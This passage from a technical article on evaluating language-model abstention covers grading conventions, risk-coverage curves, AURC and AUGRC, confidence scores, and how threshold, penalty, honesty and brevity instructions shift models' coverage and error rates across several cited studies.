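Two of Moon's conclusions changed with the grader. With Qwen3-30B as the grader, models were 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. With string matching, the difference was −3 points, and the effect disappeared. The other test checked whether models declined more questions they could answer correctly than they would have by ranking the questions on a separate estimate of whether they knew the answer. There was evidence of this with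 string matching but not with Qwen3-30B. However, string matching found so few abstentions that only four of the 12 versions had enough for the test. The study's other hypothesis tests, including those on stated thresholds, had the same outcomes under both graders.

High average agreement between graders can hide a problem with one model's grades. When Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b both treated a reply as an answer, they agreed on whether it was correct at least 97 percent of the time for 11 of the 12 versions, but 92 percent of the time for the released version of OLMo 3. Grading errors concentrated in one model's replies can change the ranking, while those spread evenly over two models mostly add noise to the comparison.

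### How recoding 5 percent of replies reverses a ranking

Suppose models R and S each answer 640 of 1,000 questions. R gives only exact figures, while S gives rounded figures for 50 questions, such as "about 25" for 24.8. The rule for grading rounded answers therefore affects S on only 5 percent of the questions and doesn't affect R.

| Model and grade for the 50 replies | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions | Coverage | Risk | Net score |
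|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 400 | 240 | 360 | 64% | 37.5% | +16 |
| S, wrong | 380 | 260 | 360 | 64% | 40.6% | +12 |
| S, abstentions | 380 | 210 | 410 | 59% | 35.6% | +17 |
| S, correct | 430 | 210 | 360 | 64% | 32.8% | +22 |

If the rounded answers are graded as wrong, R dominates S because it has the same coverage and lower risk. If they are graded as correct, S dominates R. If they are graded as abstentions, S has lower risk but also lower coverage, so neither model dominates, although S is one point ahead on net score. These results can differ without any grading mistake, because each row applies a defensible rule consistently.

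### A procedure for grading

1. Write the rule down before grading, with an example for each kind of doubtful reply, and save the grader's full prompt. To find cases that the rule misses, Haas and colleagues graded each reply ten times with the grader's randomness turned up, then read the replies whose grades varied most.

2. Hide the name of the model from the grader, and use the same grader and prompt for every model. Writing style can still give a model away, so it helps to check the results with a grader from another company. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it matched human grading better than three alternatives, but it also graded other Gemini models.

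3. Label a random sample from each model by hand, without looking at the grader's decisions, and add some replies on which two graders disagree. Report agreement separately for each model. Moon's 20 random replies per version are enough for an overall figure but too few for this, since a single error changes a version's agreement by 5 points. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages three grades per reply and lets the grader answer "unknown". Averaging reduces random errors, but it can't correct a rule that treats one model's style unfairly.

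4. Repeat the key comparisons under a second coding that has also passed a hand check, switching hedges, vague answers and unfinished replies to their other plausible grade. If the ranking changes, publish both operating points for each model and state which replies caused the difference.

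## Tracing a model's full curve

Once the answers have grades, an evaluator can trace a model's whole risk-coverage curve from a single run. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Make a forced-answer run and grade every answer.
2. Give each answer a confidence score.
3. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
4. Go down the list and record the coverage and risk after each answer.

Stopping at any place in the list has the same effect as setting a threshold there, so the list contains every operating point the score allows.

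Some replies don't fit this procedure. GPT-5-mini declined 1.5 percent of the SimpleQA questions even in its forced-answer run, so its curve would stop at 98.5 percent coverage. Garbled replies contain no answer to score. Zhang and colleagues removed a question from their comparison if any method gave an unusable reply to it, because an invented confidence score would distort the ranking. Most of the unusable replies came from the baseline models, so counting them as errors would have made the paper's proposed method look better by comparison. But removing these questions makes a model that often produces garbled text look better than it is, so the number removed should appear next to the curve.

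### A curve from ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table lists its answers from most to least confident. The last column shows what the risk would be if the confidence score had ranked all six right answers first.

| Place | Grade | Coverage | Wrong so far | Risk | Risk with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | correct | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
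| 3 | correct | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 5 | correct | 50% | 1 | 20.0% | 0% |
| 6 | correct | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 8 | correct | 80% | 2 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 4 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

AURC, the average of the ten risks, is 18.9 percent. The curve is jagged because there are only ten answers, so each one changes the risk a lot, especially at low coverage. If the most confident answer had been wrong, the risk at 10 percent coverage would have been 100 percent.

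Two reference curves make the area easier to interpret. Random withholding, like the earlier coin toss, keeps the risk flat on average, here at 40 percent, which gives an area of 0.4. With perfect selection, the risk stays at zero until the right answers run out at 60 percent coverage, then climbs to 40 percent, which gives an area of 0.113. A useful score gives a curve between these two, while a score that tends to rank wrong answers above right ones gives a curve above the flat one.

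All three lines meet at full coverage, so the confidence score affects only the rest of the curve.

### Five confidence scores

Token probability is the score that takes the least computation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. Zhang and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities over the final answer, leaving out any preceding reasoning. One weakness is that the score reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about the fact. A model that splits its probability between "NYC" and "New York" gives either answer a low score, even if it gives almost no probability to any other city.

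P(True) is the model's own probability that its answer is true. A second prompt shows the model the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" has a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes in its reply, such as 85 out of 100.

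Semantic entropy measures agreement among samples. Zhang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question with the randomness turned up, then grouped those that meant the same thing. If group c contains a share p<sub>c</sub> of the samples, then

entropy = −Σ p<sub>c</sub> ln p<sub>c</sub>.

Ten samples have an entropy of 0 if they all agree and 0.80 if they split into groups of seven, two and one. Lower entropy counts as higher confidence.

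A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on graded answers to other questions, using the hidden state at the last token of each answer.

| Score | Access needed | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | token probabilities | none |
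| P(True) | token probabilities | one short prompt |
| Stated confidence | text only | at most one prompt |
| Semantic entropy | text only | several more answers, and a check of which ones agree |
| Probe | hidden states and graded training answers | very little after training |

The choice of score often depends on how much access there is to the models. If one of the models in a comparison is available only through a service that returns text, stated confidence and semantic entropy are the only scores in the table that work for all of them.

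### The curve belongs to a model and a score together

A good model can look bad when the score used to decide which answers to withhold is poor at identifying wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues applied three such scores to the same models' answers at the same coverage, on three sets of factual questions. On average, 59 percent of the answers withheld using token probability were wrong, compared with 75 percent using P(True) and 85 percent using semantic entropy.

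Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found an even clearer difference with one model, Qwen3-14B. They kept its answers fixed and changed only the selector, the program that decided which answers to release. One selector used P(True), rescaled to match observed accuracy. For the other, they trained an add-on to the model on 8,000 graded answers. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the trained selector raised average coverage from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and lowered risk from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. Someone who saw only these two operating points would conclude that one model dominated another, although both points came from the same model's answers.

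The trained selector was less useful on questions from a different source. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, it beat P(True) but scored below a system that always abstains. A trained score should therefore be checked on the questions used in the comparison.

Which confidence score works best also differs between models. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with a probe on TriviaQA. It measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

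| Model | AUROC with semantic entropy | AUROC with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Llama ranks ahead of Qwen under semantic entropy but behind it under the probe, so using the same score for both models is not enough to make the comparison fair. It is safer to trace each model's curve with at least two scores and, if the order changes, to say which score a claim depends on.

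Qwen did worse with semantic entropy partly because it often gave the same answer every time, whether or not that answer was right. Many right and wrong answers therefore tied at zero entropy, where no threshold can separate them. Zhang and colleagues put tied answers in random order, which makes the curve flat, on average, across a tie at the top of the ranking. If 40 percent of a model's answers tie at zero and 15 percent of those are wrong, no threshold on that score will reliably bring the risk below 15 percent. Phillips and colleagues found a similar floor for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. With entropy-based scores, its risk never fell to 15 percent at any useful coverage, though adding the probe's score lowered the floor.

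No score was best in every study. P(True) did better than token probability in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but Goren and colleagues found the reverse when they scored single claims in biographies written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. AURC was 0.443 with stated confidence, 0.523 with the best score based on token probabilities, and 0.694 with P(True). P(True) had an AUROC of 0.35 on the original claims, so it tended to rank false claims above true ones.

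A high curve is therefore unambiguous evidence against a model only at full coverage, where the score plays no part.

### Thresholds in prompts, families of prompts and retrained models

Other ways to get several operating points have the advantage of testing the model's own decision to abstain. However, each point needs a new run, and the answers may change along with the number of abstentions.

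The simplest way to trace a curve is to state a confidence threshold in the prompt and vary it. Goren and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on biographies of 36 people. They asked for only information the models were at least 10, 50 or 90 percent confident about and, in a separate prompt, asked the models to revise a finished biography by the same standard. The points for the three thresholds lay close together, with no consistent trend towards lower risk and lower coverage as the threshold rose. Selective abstraction, which applies the threshold outside the model to its stated confidence, gave a smooth curve. The models' stated confidence was therefore informative, but they didn't act on it when given a threshold in the prompt. Models can respond just as weakly to stated penalties, so a cluster of points is a common result.

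A family of prompts may trace little more of the curve. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had 11 models list the information needed to answer a multiple-choice question, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average rating reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced mean coverage only from 94.5 to 93.7 percent, and raising it to 0.9 reduced coverage to 87.6 percent. Two variants of the procedure gave 88.6 and 86.5 percent at 0.9. Together, these settings covered only a short stretch at the high-coverage end of the curve. The points also may not lie on a single curve, because the final prompt contains only the items the model rated highly enough, which can change its answer.

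Retraining can spread the points further. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of a model with different error penalties. On hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the copy with no penalty answered nearly everything, with a risk of 11.4 percent. A penalty of 1 gave about 94 percent coverage and 6.7 percent risk, and a penalty of 10 gave 66 percent coverage and 4.2 percent risk.

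Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduced correct answers by about 25 per 100 questions and wrong answers by 3.5. That exchange is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as a correct one does good. The copy with the larger penalty is therefore better for someone who actually faces a penalty of 10, and worse for someone who faces a penalty of 5.

These points show what a training method can produce rather than what any one model can do, because each copy may also have learned to solve different problems. The range is also limited, since a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every logic puzzle. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to adjust to the penalty stated in its prompt, but its behavior changed only slightly.

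Zhang and colleagues had less success in spreading the points. They used TruthRL, a training method that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 percent. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's coverage after training with these rewards was 51.7, 50.6 and 47.0 percent.

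In a separate series of runs, a reward of −1 left coverage nearly full. Raising the reward to −0.9 moves the threshold only from 0 to 5 percent, but it made coverage drop suddenly, and further increases made little difference. The two groups used different models, tasks and training methods, so their results don't show which of these differences explains why the points were spread out in one case and clustered in the other.

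### Why a model trained to abstain has only part of a curve

When a model declines questions on its own, there are no answers to those questions to rank. Its native point reflects only the questions it answered, and an outside score can only withhold more of those answers. The curve therefore starts at low coverage and ends at the native point.

Zhang and colleagues traced such a partial curve by training a probe on the answers that a TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B gave when it did not abstain. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the model answered only 20 percent, so the curve stopped there. They compared this model with a version trained only to answer accurately and then filtered with a probe. On TriviaQA the two curves largely overlapped. On PopQA and a set of search-engine questions, the TruthRL version was competitive at low coverage, and sometimes better, but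 did worse near its native point. Comparing the two versions only at that point would not have shown how the result changed with coverage.

A forced-answer prompt might recover the missing part of the curve, but the model's training makes it less likely to follow the instruction. Zhang and colleagues note that it remains difficult to change such a model's answer rate through prompting. If the prompt does work, the evaluator should score and sort all the answers from the forced-answer run together rather than add the new ones to the old curve.

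Areas under partial curves can be compared only if the curves span the same range of coverage. Goren and colleagues therefore compared their method with each of two alternatives using only the range that the pair shared. For gpt-oss-120b, the area for their method was 0.446 in one comparison and 0.167 in the other. The method and the biographies were the same in both, so the difference reflects the range, not a difference in quality.

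### Excess AURC and generalized risk

Even perfect selection leaves some area under the curve if the model makes errors. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, subtract that unavoidable part and call the remainder excess AURC. If r is the risk at full coverage, the area under the perfect-selection line is approximately

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

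The formula is a good approximation for large sets of questions. For an image classifier with a risk of about 29 percent on 10,000 pictures, the exact sum and the formula both gave 0.048. With ten answers the formula is too rough (0.094 instead of 0.113), so the exact sum is better. In the example above, excess AURC is 0.189 − 0.113, or 0.076. A perfect score would have an excess of zero, but in general excess AURC still depends partly on accuracy.

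Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. An error at the top of the ranking raises the risk at every coverage, especially where few answers have been released. Among 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in 500th place.

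They propose to replace risk with generalized risk, which divides the wrong answers released so far by all the questions. This is the same quantity as the error rate. The area under its curve, AUGRC, is the average error rate across all thresholds. An error in first place then counts only about twice as much as one in 500th place. AUGRC can also be calculated without drawing a curve:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)².

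Here accuracy is the share of correct answers in the forced-answer run. The formula gives the probability that two answers drawn at random are both wrong, or that only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. For the ten answers above, AUROC is 20/24 and AUGRC is 0.12. AUGRC would be 0.08 with perfect selection and 0.20 with random withholding.

The two areas can disagree about which model is better. In the following example, models T and U each answer ten questions.

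| Measure | Model T | Model U |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the wrong answers | 1, 8, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.358 | 0.302 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.140 | 0.195 |

T gets more answers right and ranks its answers better overall, but U has the better AURC because T's most confident answer is wrong. Traub and colleagues constructed a similar case with 20 predictions and found another in real data. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six image collections, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six collections.

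In their real example, a few confident errors accounted for the difference, and many of them were on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabeled. This can also happen with factual questions. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that has learned the right one will probably give it with high confidence, and the grader will mark it as an error near the top of the ranking. Checking each model's most confident errors by hand before calculating AURC is an easy precaution.

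AURC's ranking of U above T is partly justified. U has the lower risk at 10, 20 and 30 percent coverage, the models tie at 40 percent, and T has the lower risk at higher coverage. A very cautious user should therefore prefer U, but AUGRC hides U's advantage at low coverage, just as AURC hides T's at higher coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random, which few real users do. If a use is known to need high coverage, evaluators can compute the area over that range alone, as Traub and colleagues suggest for AUGRC. Between 70 and 100 percent coverage, T's average risk is 28 percent and U's is 47 percent.

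## What abstention and honesty instructions change

A benchmark prompt usually contains more than the question. It may invite the model to reply "I don't know", state a penalty for errors, or ask for an honest or a short answer. Such an instruction can change a model's operating point in three ways. It can move the model along its risk-coverage curve, so that the model withholds more of its doubtful answers but leaves the rest the same. It can make the model withhold answers at random, which lowers coverage and leaves risk unchanged. It can also change the answers themselves, which gives the model a different curve. The error rate over all questions may drop in all three cases, so a drop isn't enough to tell which of them happened.

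### A test for movement along the curve

A forced-answer run can separate these effects because the model then answers nearly every question, including those it declines under the instruction.

The simplest version of the test requires only totals, such as those for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). At 36.8 percent coverage, the model's risk was 57 percent. It would have been about 78 percent if the model had withheld answers at random. With perfect selection, the model would have kept all 21.8 right answers per 100 questions from its forced-answer run and given only 15 wrong ones, for a risk of 41 percent. Its actual risk was a little more than halfway from 78 percent down to 41 percent.

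This calculation assumes that the instruction left the answers alone. An evaluator who has the replies to individual questions can check that. Let R<sub>all</sub> be the risk in the forced-answer run and R<sub>own</sub> the risk of the answers that the model gives under the instruction. Let R<sub>kept</sub> be the risk of the forced answers to just the questions that the model also answers under the instruction. Then

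R<sub>all</sub> − R<sub>own</sub> = (R<sub>all</sub> − R<sub>kept</sub>) + (R<sub>kept</sub> − R<sub>own</sub>).

The first bracket measures selection and is close to zero if the model withholds at random. The second measures the change in the answers.

Moon published enough detail for the full calculation. In one prompt, Moon told the 12 versions of small open models to abstain below a threshold of 0.75 and to "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." On average they answered 45 of 500 questions. R<sub>all</sub> was 53 percent, R<sub>kept</sub> 15 percent and R<sub>own</sub> 16 percent. Selection lowered risk by 38 points. Changed answers raised it by about 2 points, which is well within the margin of error, so the prompt moved the models along their curves.

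The first bracket can be close to zero for two reasons. The model may have no useful confidence signal, in which case its curve is flat and no instruction could have helped, or it may have a good signal that it doesn't use when deciding whether to abstain. Ranking the forced answers by an outside score distinguishes the two cases. Moon took the same number of answers with the highest P(True), and their risk was 13 percent. The difference from 15 percent could be noise, so the models chose which questions to answer about as well as ranking by P(True) would have.

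### Instructions that invite the model to abstain

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, let a model answer or abstain, then asked for its best guess on each question where it had abstained. This needs fewer replies than a separate forced-answer run. It can't show directly whether an instruction changed the answers the model did give, but the total share of wrong answers, including guesses, is a good indication.

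On PopQA, when told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5-mini answered 29 percent of the questions (coverage) and got 22 percent of those answers wrong (risk). With its guesses included, 52 percent of its answers were wrong, compared with 54 percent without the instruction (both figures calculated from the published rates). The instruction therefore lowered risk almost entirely by changing which questions the model answered. Of the other two models given the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70 percent of the questions, while Llama 3 8B answered 0.2 percent.

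Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found much weaker selection in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice with four options, and GPT-4o got 63.7 percent right when it had to choose. They added a fifth option for abstaining, with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions, but its risk on the rest was 30.9 percent, only about 5 points below its 36.3 percent risk when it had to answer every question.

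That is close to random withholding, even though the model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. The warning may partly explain this. It was false, since every question had a correct option, and it gave the model a reason to abstain that was unrelated to what the model knew. The prompt also affected which answers GPT-4o preferred. On 18 percent of the questions, the option it now rated highest among the original four was different from its earlier choice.

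Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added the option "Unknown" to 1,000 logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Three recent models chose it 34.5 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Without that option, the models got about 66 percent of those puzzles right. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model wrote that it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions made little difference.

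As Ling and colleagues conclude, the extra option can trigger abstention on problems that a model can solve. But their figures also show that the puzzles the models abstained on were harder than average, and random guessing would have got half of those right. The models got 79 percent of all the puzzles right without the option, and with it, risk fell from 21 percent to about 9 percent. Much of this result therefore looks like the normal effect of a stricter threshold for answering.

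Grading is also a problem, because "Unknown" can be the correct label in these puzzles when the premises neither prove nor refute a conclusion. When Ling and colleagues asked the models to explain their choice, the explanation in at least 94.6 percent of cases was that the puzzle was unanswerable. Some of these replies may be mistakes in logic rather than abstentions. If all of them count as wrong answers, risk is about 41 percent instead of 9 percent.

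The table applies the simple version of the test to all of these results.

| Models, questions and instruction | Coverage | Risk with random withholding | Observed risk | Risk with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA, no rule stated | 37% | 78% | 57% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini, PopQA, "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 52% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, PopQA, same instruction | 70% | 43% | 33% | 19% |
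| 12 small open versions, "I abstain" line | 9% | 53% | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, multiple-choice SimpleQA, warning | 43% | 36% | 31% | 0% |
| Three models, logic puzzles, "Unknown" option | 65% | 21% | 9% | 0% |

### Stated thresholds and penalties

A stated threshold is meant to replace each model's own threshold for answering. A model complies if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right is above the stated threshold. Nobody can observe that probability directly, but Moon points out two consequences of compliance that anyone can check. Coverage must not rise when the threshold rises, and the model must not answer a question at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one. A model that always abstains passes both checks, so passing them doesn't prove compliance.

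Kalai and colleagues tested thresholds on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models that were at the frontier in early 2026. Their prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below the threshold, and that abstaining would earn the same percentage of the credit for a correct answer, for example 75 percent. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. The table gives the average points per question after conversion to error penalties. Moon's paper reproduces the last two columns.

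| Model | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 1, t = 0.5 stated | L = 3, t = 0.75 stated | L = 9, t = 0.9 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.43 | +0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | +0.05 | +0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.07 | +0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped all four models at a penalty of 1. At penalties of 3 and 9, always abstaining would have scored zero, higher than any of them. A score is below zero exactly when risk is above 1 − t, where t is the threshold, so more than 25 percent of each model's answers were wrong at a threshold of 0.75, and more than 10 percent at 0.9. The models became more cautious as the threshold rose, but not enough to bring their scores up to zero. Their order also changed, and Gemini 3 Pro went from first at a penalty of 3 to last at 9.

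Moon used the same wording on smaller models, with and without the "I abstain" line. These are the shares of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

| Models and prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 small open versions, rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| The same, with the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rule only | 10% | 53% | 54% | 59% |
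| The same, with the "I abstain" line | 53% | 88% | 89% | 92% |
| Phi-4, rule only | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| The same, with the "I abstain" line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised the 12 versions' average abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 0.8 points. Abstention could not rise much from an average of 93 percent, but Phi-4's could have risen far more than the 2.6 points it did.

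Without the line, the 12 versions abstained 5.5 points less at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5, so they failed the first check. They failed the second check on 13.5 percent of questions on average, and the released version of OLMo 3 failed it on 40 percent. Moon acknowledges that stating a threshold might change a model's beliefs about its answers, which could explain some of the reversals.

Frequent abstention can also lower scores. At a threshold of 0.5, the 12 versions given the "I abstain" line had 7 percent coverage and scored about 5 points per 100 questions. Moon also applied the threshold externally, using P(True) rescaled on graded answers to the same questions, which gave 46 percent coverage and about 18 points.

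Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, stated only the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties of up to 100. Abstention hardly changed, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which the models got most answers wrong. A second prompt instructing the models to use their confidence in deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

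Wang and colleagues also applied Chow's rule themselves, using the confidence that the models stated. For penalties L of 10 and above, they divided each average score by 1 + L so that large penalties would not dominate. GPT-5-nano's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from −0.69 to just below zero. Always abstaining would have scored zero, so this gain shows that answering fewer questions helped, but not necessarily that the questions to answer were well chosen.

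Zong and colleagues varied all three payoffs for GPT-5-mini. If a correct answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and an abstention earns g, answering pays when

p × a − (1 − p) × b > g, which means p > (b + g) / (a + b).

The second column below uses this formula. Coverage is calculated from the other published rates because the coverage printed for the first row does not agree with them.

| Correct / wrong / abstain | Answering pays above | Coverage | Risk |
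|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 41.8% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 44.5% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 43% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 did not change coverage, but multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 cut it to 43 percent, so the model did respond to the size of the reward. With that larger reward, however, even an answer certain to be correct earns 39 points less than an abstention, so a model that followed the scoring rule would have abstained on every question.

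### Whether the frontier and small-model results conflict

The models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon's mostly did not, although both studies used the same wording. The most likely reason for this difference is that the frontier models are more capable. In both studies, models usually scored below zero when the stated threshold was 0.75. One exception in Moon's study was OLMo 2 32B, which scored +0.33.

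Moon has some direct evidence on whether models follow an abstention threshold. In a simpler task, the prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 small model versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, and in three model families the larger model responded more to the threshold than the smaller one.

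Wang and colleagues also tested fairly strong models, so capability doesn't explain their flat results. Their prompt differed in never naming a threshold, so a model had to work out for itself that a penalty of 9 requires 90 percent confidence. Kalai and colleagues report that wording their rule as a penalty seemed to work about as well, but their example of that wording also names the threshold. The missing threshold is a plausible explanation for the flat results, but it is untested because none of these studies compares prompts with and without a named threshold on the same frontier model.

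When Kumaran and colleagues raised the stated confidence threshold for GPT-4o from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, the model abstained more often, as it should, but it was far too cautious at low thresholds. When its confidence was 80 percent, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46 percent. Moon notes that it abstained on 47 percent of the questions at a threshold of 10 percent, even though a blind guess among four options has a 25 percent chance of being right.

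### Why wording can outweigh stakes

Moon argues that a threshold works only if the model has the option to abstain, has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compares that estimate with the threshold. Naming the reply "I abstain" affects only the first condition and has an immediate effect. Stating a numerical threshold does not have its intended effect unless the other two conditions are also met.

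Small models seem to fail at comparing the probability with the threshold, since they barely used the threshold even when the prompt supplied the probability. A model that can make this comparison may still barely use the threshold on real questions. Qwen3-14B did fairly well on the simple task, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed its abstention rate on real questions by only 3.4 points.

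Kumaran and colleagues showed that confidence influences abstention, at least in Gemma 3 27B. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished confident from doubtful answers, then strengthened or weakened it without changing the prompt. Abstention ranged from 66.5 percent with the pattern weakened to 7 percent with it strengthened. Risk ranged only from 41 to 46 percent, so the intervention moved the model a long way along a nearly flat curve. The curve was nearly flat because Gemma's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

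Other parts of a prompt can weaken the effect of the stakes. Wang and colleagues' prompt named "ABSTAIN" as a possible reply but also asked for the model's "best answer", and the models may have followed that request and ignored the penalty. Small changes in phrasing also affect how often models abstain. Moon expressed the threshold of 0.75 in several ways, and average abstention was 10 percent for a plain instruction to answer only if more than 75 percent sure, 24 percent for a rule in points, and 35 percent for a version that named "I don't know" as the reply and listed the points. Abstention averaged 55 percent when the prompt told models to say "I don't know" if they did not know and gave no threshold.

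### Honesty and brevity in ordinary system prompts

Most users never state a threshold. The instructions a model does receive are often in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, and many ask for honesty or short replies.

Zong and colleagues added five honesty principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, to a prompt that already listed payoffs and asked for a confidence rating. On PopQA, GPT-5-mini's coverage fell from 68 to 56 percent and its risk from 42 to 36 percent. The model gave about 12 fewer answers per 100 questions, of which roughly 8 would have been wrong and 4 right. Withholding the same number at random would have removed about 5 wrong answers and 7 right ones. The total share of wrong answers, including forced guesses, stayed at about 55 percent, so the principles made the model more selective without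 improving its underlying accuracy.

Whether an honesty prompt beats an outside threshold on stated confidence can depend on the model. At the same coverage, the full prompt gave Llama 3 8B a risk of 51.5 percent, compared with 57.1 percent for ranking its answers by stated confidence. For GPT-5-mini, the ranking gave the lower risk, 32.3 percent compared with 35.5 percent for the prompt.

The request for a confidence rating had a larger effect than the principles. When Zong and colleagues removed the request, GPT-5-mini's coverage fell from 56 to 25 percent. Evaluators often ask for stated confidence to trace a curve, but asking can shift the operating point they are trying to measure. Moon avoided this problem by asking for the rating in a second turn, after the model had answered.

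Requests for brevity, by contrast, seem to make models abstain less. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the 12 versions' average abstention at a threshold of 0.75 fell from 20 to 9 percent. The effect was greatest on copies of OLMo 3 that Moon had trained to abstain below a stated threshold. They answered 1 percent of the questions at 0.75, and at least 93 percent once the prompt asked for a short reply. A short format may leave no natural place to admit doubt, though Moon did not test the cause. These figures measure only how often the models answered, not whether brevity also made the answers worse.

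Such instructions are also easy to test on the wrong questions. *AbstentionBench*, which Moon discusses, as do Ling and colleagues, measures whether models decline questions that have no answer. An instruction that makes a model decline more questions of every kind would do well there, and only questions with known answers can show how many correct replies the model loses.

### A prompt grid for every model

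The following nine runs are enough to see how a model responds to instructions. Each uses the same questions, sampling settings and grader.

| Run | Text added to the question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | native point |
| 2 | never abstain, guess if unsure | risk at full coverage, and answers for the test |
| 3 | say "I don't know" if you do not know | effect of permission alone |
| 4 | threshold of 0.5, with the scoring rule | response to low stakes |
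| 5 | threshold of 0.9, with the scoring rule | response to high stakes |
| 6 | run 4 plus a line naming the abstention reply | low stakes when abstaining is plainly allowed |
| 7 | run 5 plus the same line | high stakes when abstaining is plainly allowed |
| 8 | the system prompt planned for actual use | operating point in use |
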